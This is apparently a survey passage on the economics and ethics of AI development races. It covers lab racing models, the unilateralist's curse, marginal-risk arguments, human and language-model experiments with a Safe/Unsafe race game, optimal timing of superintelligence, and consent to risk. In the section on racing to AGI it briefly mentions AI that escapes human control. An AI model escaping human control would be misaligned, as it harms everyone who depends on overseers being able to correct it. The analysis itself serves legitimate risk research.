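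When one of three racing labs delays by a month, the value of its prospects falls by about 0.25 percent because profits come later, and by another 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize. The delay also lowers the hazard, which improves the lab's chance of surviving to collect those profits, but a lab that slows alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together. It therefore accepts the delay only if a joint delay would reduce the total hazard by at least three times 0.0275, or about 0.083. If a common rule slows every lab equally, each keeps the same odds of winning and benefits from the whole reduction, so a reduction of 0.0025 is enough.

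| Forces at work | Fall in total hazard needed to justify a month's delay | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and shared loss | 0.083 | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize only | 0.0275 | 37 months | 33% |
| Shared loss only | 0.0075 | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.0025 | 69 months | 6% |

Either the prize or bearing only a third of the danger would be enough to make the labs move faster than they would under a common rule, but it takes both to produce the 18-month race. The two effects multiply because bearing a third of the danger triples the weight each lab gives to every reason to hurry, including the prize.

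Gan relied on the AI Futures Project's judgements for the 18 months and the 75 percent, assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to make this their best choice. The model therefore shows only how strong an incentive the prize would have to be for labs to race this hard, not whether real labs do so. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, and the shared loss explains slightly more of the difference than the prize does.

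One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it slows to the pace the rule would set, its two rivals reduce their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This drop of 18 percentage points is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve, though it is still a large effect for a single company.

Requiring more safety research also works poorly in the model without a limit on speed. If every lab has to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety instead of 5, the risk falls only to 54 percent, because the labs respond by putting more into capability research. Combining the same safety requirement with a common speed rule lowers the risk to 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. It provides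 for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

More surprisingly, labs in the model would slow to the coordinated pace if each published all its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the AI models of all three, so a lab could no longer leave most of the danger to the others. In practice, however, labs publish late and leave things out. Publication would also help rivals abroad, an effect the model does not include.

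### More rivals

In these models, more competitors usually mean more danger, but the reasons differ. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) holds the industry's total resources fixed and finds that dividing them among more firms shifts resources towards speed. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power, bears a smaller share of the danger and has one more rival to take the prize from. The chance of catastrophe in that model is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five.

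Those figures assume that adding labs doesn't change the total danger at any given common speed. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may slow down somewhat as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five labs.

The number of actors matters even when nobody wants a prize and everyone cares about the whole loss. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any member of a group can act on behalf of all, the action happens if even one member wrongly believes that it is good.

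When several labs can each take a step, the most optimistic lab decides whether it is taken, even if the labs' estimates are right on average. Suppose the step's true value is −1 and each lab estimates it separately, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A lab will think the step worthwhile if its error is above +1, which has a 16 percent chance. The chance that at least one lab goes ahead is 58 percent with five labs (1 − 0.84^5) and 82 percent with ten.

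If a majority of the five labs had to agree, the chance of taking the bad step would be only 3 percent. Giving every lab a veto would lower that chance further, but it would also block a step with a true value of +1 58 percent of the time, because one pessimistic lab could stop it.

A lab that cannot arrange a vote can still learn from its rivals' restraint. If nine competent rivals could have taken the step and did not, that is evidence that the tenth lab's estimate is too high. The evidence is weak if they held back because they lacked money or skill. The curse is also weaker when the labs make similar errors. If all ten rely on the same mistaken report, the chance that at least one goes ahead stays at 16 percent.

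### "The others are already taking the risk"

A competitor may still argue that its own contribution to the risk is small. It says that its rivals will continue anyway, so only its marginal risk matters, which is the amount its participation adds to the total. This argument is partly sound, since an action's expected value depends on the difference it makes, but it works only if that difference is in fact small.

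If each of five firms has an independent probability p of causing the catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)^5. One firm's participation changes the outcome only if that firm causes the catastrophe and the other four do not, so it adds p × (1 − p)^4 to the total risk.

| Each firm's own risk | Total risk | Reduction if one firm stops | Reduction if all five stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.96% | 4.9% |
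| 10% | 41% | 6.6% | 41% |
| 50% | 97% | 3.1% | 97% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 0.009% | 99.999% |

When the risks are small and independent, this argument gives a firm almost no excuse, because its rivals barely reduce the risk it adds. If a firm and its four rivals each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the firm raises the total chance by 0.96 percentage points, only 4 percent less than if it acted alone. If each firm's chance is 1 in 10,000, the reduction is only 0.04 percent.

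The argument becomes strong only when a catastrophe is likely anyway. In this example, a firm's marginal risk is largest when each firm's own risk is 20 percent, and shrinks as that risk rises further. At 90 percent, each of the five can truthfully say that stopping would reduce the total risk by less than 1 in 10,000, although together they make the catastrophe practically certain. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, because it has more than one sufficient cause.

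Parfit discussed a case of this kind in *Reasons and Persons*. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit thought we should also ask what people do together. A firm therefore can't judge whether its conduct is defensible by its marginal risk alone.

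When firms share a common cause of risk, one firm's decision to stop can also make no difference, even if the probability of catastrophe is not high. Suppose all five firms use the same training method, and there is a 10 percent chance that the method leads to catastrophe for anyone who uses it. The total risk is 10 percent whether one firm continues or all five do, so a firm that stops alone does not reduce it. The risk disappears only if all five stop. Shared dangers therefore provide the best support both for the claim that one firm makes no difference and for a rule that binds every firm.

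The marginal calculation also takes the rivals' behaviour as fixed. In Gan's model, the two other labs slow down when one does, so the restrained lab's influence is greater than its own share of the danger. The reverse can happen too, since each new entrant gives the others a reason to hurry. And when every firm treats the others' risk as the background, no firm is left to account for that background. (A firm may claim instead that its participation makes the race safer, which is a different argument.)

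Whether the calculation is useful depends on who is deciding. A firm that cannot influence the others should use its marginal risk to predict what stopping would achieve, but a regulator who can stop all five should use the last column of the table.

### How people behave in a small race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Participants could see their rival's last choice and both companies' progress.

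Safe development moved a company forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and earned it more in every round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level. A winner or joint winner might then lose all its earnings to a setback. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, reaching a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent if it had chosen Unsafe in every round.

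The rules imply these average earnings for a player who makes the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Safe against a safe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5.4 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10 percent, always choosing Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the better of the two policies is whichever one the rival uses.

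The experiment was designed to compare 60 with 90 percent, and participants chose Unsafe about equally often at both levels. The researchers later added a 10 percent version, but from the second round on, the difference between it and the other two was not statistically significant. A separate test of participants' willingness to take risks also did not predict who would play Unsafe.

The rival's behaviour mattered more. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80 to 90 percent higher if the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. When both had played Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. This estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left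 out players' first choices. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

The paper attributes trailing players' behaviour to a fear of falling behind, but the rules of the experiment could also explain it. Only a winner or joint winner could suffer the setback, so a player who was clearly losing could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment each round without danger unless he caught up. In a race towards a shared catastrophe, the losers would suffer too, so the effect might be weaker. The experiment also left out harm to others, because each player's risk threatened only that player's own earnings.

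### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026) had language models play the same game and compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The seven models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 was at 33 percent, and GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 percent.

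Even where their averages were similar, people and models played differently. When the researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, human players appeared in all eleven, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe patterns, and about half of GPT-5.4-nano's fitted none of the eleven. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap in progress, and for two of the Gemini models it was the stated level of risk.

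The researchers also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 percent of its decisions when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last, which resembles the human pattern. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent).

Such choices may reflect little understanding of the race. When Pham and colleagues audited another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. Its choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with arbitrary letters, although the game was the same. The seven models in the main comparison may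 track the race better, but their rates of Unsafe play alone cannot show whether they weighed the risk.

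## When is a small risk of catastrophe worth taking?

A competitor who takes small risks of catastrophe seriously may still have good reason to accept one. Refusing a dangerous step leaves other dangers in place, such as the harm of waiting or a rival who takes the step less carefully. Those dangers may also be small and uncertain, but a competitor who counts the small risks of taking the step must count these too.

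### Better us than them

A company that fears a technology may build it anyway, on the grounds that somebody will and a careful developer is better than a careless one. Whether this is right depends on four numbers. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if the company stays out. If it enters, it wins the race with probability w, and its victory carries a risk s. If the rival wins instead, the risk is r′, which may be higher than r because the rival now has to hurry. The total risk after entry is

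w × s + (1 − w) × r′.

Entry makes the world safer if this is less than r, which means that

w × (r′ − s) > r′ − r.

The left side is the benefit of sometimes having a more careful winner, and the right side is the harm done by making the rival hurry.

| Rival's risk if the company stays out | Rival's risk if it enters | Company's own risk | Chance of winning it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 2% | any |
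| 3% | 4% | 2% | over 50% |
| 3% | 5% | 2% | over 67% |
| 3% | 4% | 2.5% | over 67% |
| 3% | 4% | 3% | entry cannot help |

The argument is strong when the rival is already going as fast as it can, because entry then does no harm and even a slight chance of a safer winner is an improvement. A careful company might also invent safety methods that its rival adopts, so entry could lower the risk even if the company never wins.

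But the company is judging its own carefulness. If two rivals each believe that their own risk is 2 percent and the other's is 4 percent, at least one of them is wrong. The company's risk is also likely to rise as it tries harder to win. Suppose cutting safety work raises its chance of winning from 40 to 60 percent and its own risk from 2 to 3.5 percent. If the rival's risk is 4 percent, the total risk rises from 3.2 to 3.7 percent. Both totals are higher than the 3 percent risk if the company stays out.

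The formula treats every outcome short of catastrophe as equally good, an assumption that a country racing against a hostile power would not accept. If a safe victory for the rival is 5 percent as bad as a catastrophe, the required chance of winning in the second row falls from 50 to 14 percent. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how bad losing would be.

### Should a country race?

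In 2024 a commission advised the US Congress to fund an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the best humans at every mental task. The same year, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the survival of the free world would depend on the race to build AGI. People who hold this view expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

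In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is against a country's own interest, even if the country is likely to win. They compare the payoffs that supporters of racing assume with their own estimates, and only the order of the numbers matters.

| What the two countries do | Payoff to the first country, according to supporters of racing | Payoff according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
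|---|---|---|
| Only the first races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the second races | 0 | 0 |

The payoff is lower when both sides race because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Racing could lead to AI that escapes human control, misuse of AI that works as intended, or a war started by a country that fears losing. Technical safety research would not solve the last two problems, and racing would leave less time for it. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

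Racing alone has a lower payoff because the lead may not last. The loser could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres, and a small lead might not bring dominance.

Even with these changes, the right-hand column shows that racing is never worse than holding back. The outcome is the same if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a country that isn't certain its rival will hold back should race if it goes by those numbers alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race. Their case depends on the claim that a country can influence its rival, since racing encourages the rival to race, while an agreement with inspections and penalties could discourage it.

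The paper also mentions that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, but leaves this out of its payoffs. If including it brings the payoff for a mutual race below zero, a country should hold back even when its rival does not.

### Annihilation or domination

Philosophers debated a similar choice in the last decade of the Cold War. The United States could keep its nuclear weapons and accept a small chance of nuclear war, or give them up and accept a larger chance of Soviet domination.

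Douglas Lackey compared the options by expected value in *Missiles and Morals* (1982) and concluded that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. The Soviet Union might then attack or threaten the United States, but a one-sided strike would kill far fewer people than a war in which both sides fired, and Lackey thought the chance of such a strike was small.

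Suppose keeping the weapons means a 2 percent chance of nuclear war, and giving them up means a 15 percent chance of domination. Disarmament then has the better expected value if nuclear war is more than 7.5 times as bad as domination. Someone who thinks it is only three times as bad should keep the weapons.

Gregory Kavka doubted that anyone could supply such numbers. In *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* (1980), he proposed a disaster avoidance principle for cases where every option risks a disaster and people can rank the probabilities and outcomes but not measure them. Under this principle, they should choose the option least likely to lead to disaster. He thought domination after disarmament was more likely than war under deterrence, so the principle favoured keeping the weapons. A rule to avoid the worst possible outcome would have favoured disarmament.

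Kavka's principle is attractive because it requires so little information, but he restricted it to disasters of roughly similar size. That restriction weakens the case for applying it to nuclear weapons. If a nuclear war could end civilisation but people could eventually recover from foreign rule, the two disasters differ too much in size for the principle to apply, and the 7.5 in the example matters again.

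Robert Goodin objected to relying on probabilities at all. He argued in *Nuclear Disarmament as a Moral Certainty* (1985) that deterrence only makes war unlikely, and that nobody knows how unlikely. If one side has no nuclear weapons, a nuclear war between the two sides is impossible, and we can know this without estimating a probability. That is an advantage, because estimates of the risk of nuclear war vary widely. But a one-sided strike would still be possible, and so would rearmament in a crisis. Someone choosing between dangers that cannot all be ruled out has to judge, at least roughly, which is more likely.

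The same difficulty now arises with AI. Some strategists want countries to deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that both these threats and an unrestrained race could escalate to nuclear war, and say they cannot determine which is more dangerous.

### What success would be worth

A risk can also be worth taking for the benefits of success. In a 2024 paper, the economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of AI killing everyone would be acceptable in exchange for economic growth of 10 percent a year. According to Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer, and the acceptable risk is much larger if AI also saves lives.

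A simplified calculation shows why. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values an average American's remaining life at about 180 times a year's consumption. Over 40 years, that makes each year of life worth 4.5 times a year's consumption. Suppose people can take a single gamble that either kills everyone at once or makes everyone richer. If only people alive today count, the highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the value of present life divided by the value of life after success:

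| When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar | Ten times the consumption | A hundred times | Ten times, and life twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| halves | 34% | 51% | 67% |
| falls to a quarter | 17% | 18% | 58% |
| falls to an eighth | 10% | 10% | 55% |

In the bottom row, extra wealth loses value so fast that going from ten to a hundred times present consumption is worth almost nothing. Longer life is different because it adds years in which to enjoy that wealth. So people who disagree about the value of being rich may still agree that a large risk is acceptable if AI would double their lifespan. The table compares the gamble only with never building the technology, and it leaves out future generations, so it can't show on its own that nearly any small risk is worth taking.

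In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction is 1 percent, spending could remove at most half of it, and the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Across a wide range of assumptions, the best amount averages more than 8 percent of GDP a year, although it can be zero if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

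Nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would improve safety, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the calculation shows that many arguments for accepting a risk leave out the option of reducing it first. A 1 percent risk may be well worth taking if the only alternative is never to build AI, but still wrong to take if a developer could cheaply halve it beforehand.

### How long to wait

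Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, with risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone now alive will eventually die if nothing changes. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left on average. Launching it immediately therefore increases life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

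Like the figures in the previous table, these limits compare launching now with never launching. Safety research may make a later launch safer, but some people will die while they wait. Bostrom's equations for this trade-off give the risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile:

| Fall in the launch risk for each year of safety work | Risk at which it is best to launch |
|---|---|
| 1% | 69% |
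| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.0% |

In the second row, when the risk is 19 percent, waiting another year would reduce it by about 2 percentage points. About 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and roughly four fifths of them would have survived the launch. The gain and the loss are about equal, so there is no further benefit to waiting.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is only 8 months. If it starts at 50 percent, the best delay is more than 9 years. If a year of work would halve the risk, even a 5 percent risk justifies waiting about 7 months. In this model, enormous risks are worth taking when safety research is slow, but only small ones are when it is fast.

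Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. This matters a lot because a catastrophe would also prevent all future lives. Häggström cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom that 10^16 people could yet live on Earth. A year's delay means about 62 million deaths. If all those future people counted equally, the delay would be worthwhile for any reduction in extinction risk greater than about 6 in a billion.

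In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's conclusion abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant defended the paper but declined to call its focus on existing people the correct standard. Another reply to the paper's critics was that voters and governments usually care even less about distant generations, and not much about living foreigners. That may explain what governments will do, but it does not justify ignoring future people.

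The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a few percent risk of catastrophe could be rational for humanity to take, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. An ageing executive who hopes to live for centuries has a personal reason to hurry deployment, which future generations do not share.

### How large is the stake?

Those 10^16 future people are at stake only if humanity would otherwise survive long enough for them to live. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this point to argue that high background risk makes preventing any one catastrophe less valuable.

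Suppose humanity faces the same chance r of ending at the start of every century, and each century it lives through is worth v. Once it has survived the start of this century, it can expect to live through 1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r centuries, including this one, so the stake is v/r. That is 5 centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 1,000 if it is 0.1 percent.

Removing this century's risk entirely is worth r × v/r, which equals v, the value of one century. A person who thinks the risk is 20 percent and one who thinks it is 0.1 percent should therefore value its removal equally. On Thorstad's assumptions, a higher risk also makes a long future less likely. The result is surprising because people who warn that humanity is in great danger usually conclude that reducing the danger is astronomically valuable.

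The usual reply is that the danger will fall. If humanity is in a temporary "time of perils" and the risk later drops to 0.01 percent per century, surviving this century gives it about 10,000 more on average. Removing a 20 percent risk now is then worth about 2,000 centuries.

In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner offered a reason to expect risk to rise with growth at first and then fall. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less and survival matters more, so a rich society should "pivot to safety", in the words of *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). A forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward* reports that he considers this the best argument for a time of perils. But he objects that the danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, while the most worrying real dangers probably come from technology. A society could therefore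 spend more on safety and still face new dangers as fast as it removes old ones.

Even if Thorstad is right, his argument does little to justify a company's decision to race. The deaths of 8 billion living people would be a huge loss even if we ignore the distant future, and Jones justifies heavy spending on safety without counting future generations. A short expected future also reduces the value of any long-term benefits the company promises.

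### When delay adds danger

If dangerous technologies already exist, halting technological progress is risky too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster progress can lower the total risk, because humanity then spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and sooner becomes rich enough to pay for safety. They make an exception for cases where policy fails badly or where speed itself causes enough danger. A later version (2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually above zero and may well be high.

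An example shows how there can be a safest speed. Suppose a dangerous stretch of progress takes one year at full speed. The background hazard is 0.01 a year at any speed. Haste adds a hazard proportional to the square of the speed, which is 0.04 a year at full speed.

| Speed | Time taken | Total background hazard | Total hazard from haste | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 year | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
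| Half | 2 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| A quarter | 4 years | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| A tenth | 10 years | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.104 |

Half speed is safest, and a quarter speed is as dangerous as full speed. Anyone going slower than half speed could be safer and get the benefits sooner by speeding up to it. Above half speed, going faster brings the benefits sooner but increases the danger. The disagreement about how fast to develop AI is partly about whether developers are going faster or slower than the safest speed.

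Gan works out when a pause helps in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A short pause is worthwhile if safety research removes more hazard during it than the existing AI adds, that is, if

(knowledge gained per month) × (total hazard still ahead) > (present hazard per month).

At the start of Gan's 18-month full-speed scenario, these numbers are 0.086, 1.386 and 0.002. A month's pause then reduces the total hazard by about 0.12, while the existing AI adds almost none. But as capability grows, the existing AI becomes more dangerous, and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. With safety research at its usual level, a pause after month 15.9 makes a catastrophe more likely. If the company stops all research and uses its computers only to serve customers, the cutoff is month 14.8.

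Gan and Bostrom therefore tend to favour different pauses. Gan finds that a one-year pause at the start, with capability research switched to safety, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Bostrom often prefers to move quickly until the AI is ready and then pause before releasing it, because researchers learn most from the actual system. Gan gets a similar result only if stronger AI makes safety research more productive and early knowledge goes out of date. If productivity triples and half the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause is month 9.

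The two models also differ in whether an AI that is finished but not yet launched can cause a catastrophe. In Bostrom's main calculations, the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can safely study the system before then. In Gan's model, a powerful AI can cause one while researchers are still studying it. If researchers could securely contain such a system, Bostrom's late pause would be much more attractive.

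Sometimes no schedule can avoid both dangers. Gan considers a regulator who promises to keep the hazard below about 5 percent a month and to delay development by at most a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. Without safety research, the strongest AI in the scenario would have 57 times the permitted hazard. Meeting the limit would take about 17 months with every computer devoted to safety, and the regulator has 30. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator will have to break one of the promises. The regulator must then choose between a greater risk of catastrophe and a greater risk of losing the lead, which is a version of the entry calculation.

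Pauses can also fail for political reasons. Bostrom warns that a pause called too early may make people unwilling to accept one later, when it would help more. Work might move to less careful developers, or chips might keep improving so that AI advances abruptly when the pause ends. Without probabilities, these possibilities are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that pausing is worse than going ahead.

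### Risking other people's lives

All these calculations are about whether a risk is worth taking, not who is entitled to take it. Häggström imagines a family in a taxi as a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse. Unlike the driver, AI companies that believe their products could kill everyone have not asked the 8 billion people they may be putting in danger.

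The taxi example is persuasive partly because the jump's expected value is so poor. For someone with 40 years to live, a 1 percent chance of death means an expected loss of almost five months, far too much to give up for five minutes. Suppose instead that one passenger is seriously ill and has a 50 percent chance of dying unless the taxi crosses now. The jump then has a good expected value, because on average it saves half a life and loses 0.04 lives among the four people in the car. It is still doubtful that the driver may jump if the other two passengers object, and expected value alone cannot explain why.

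The most common answer to the objection is that nobody could get everyone's consent. If each person could veto any project that exposed them to danger, there would be no power stations or airports. Hansson, who defended safety factors for engineers, thinks that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. Häggström accepts that the medical idea of informed consent does not suit projects that affect a whole society. He wants democratic consent instead, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

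Another answer is that refusing a risk also affects people who have not agreed. Someone with a fatal illness never consented to a delay in research that might have cured it. This is a serious point, though many people think it is worse to create a new danger than to leave an old one. Unanimous agreement is also unlikely, because people with different life expectancies would accept different risks. Suppose success would add 20 years to everyone's life. A person with 60 years left would gain on average from the gamble only if the risk of death were below 25 percent, while someone with 8 years left would gain at any risk below 71 percent. At a risk of 40 percent, either decision would leave one of them worse off.

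At a risk of 1 percent, both would gain. So a developer's claim that people would agree to a small risk is more plausible if nearly everyone exposed to it shares in the benefits, and much less plausible if most of the benefit goes to the developer's shareholders. But any such claim is a guess until somebody asks them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström urges caution about using such a figure, since a 2 percent risk for each new model would make extinction more likely than not after 35 releases.

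An election could give a government the authority to accept a certain total level of risk on its citizens' behalf, but people in other countries would face the same danger without having a vote.
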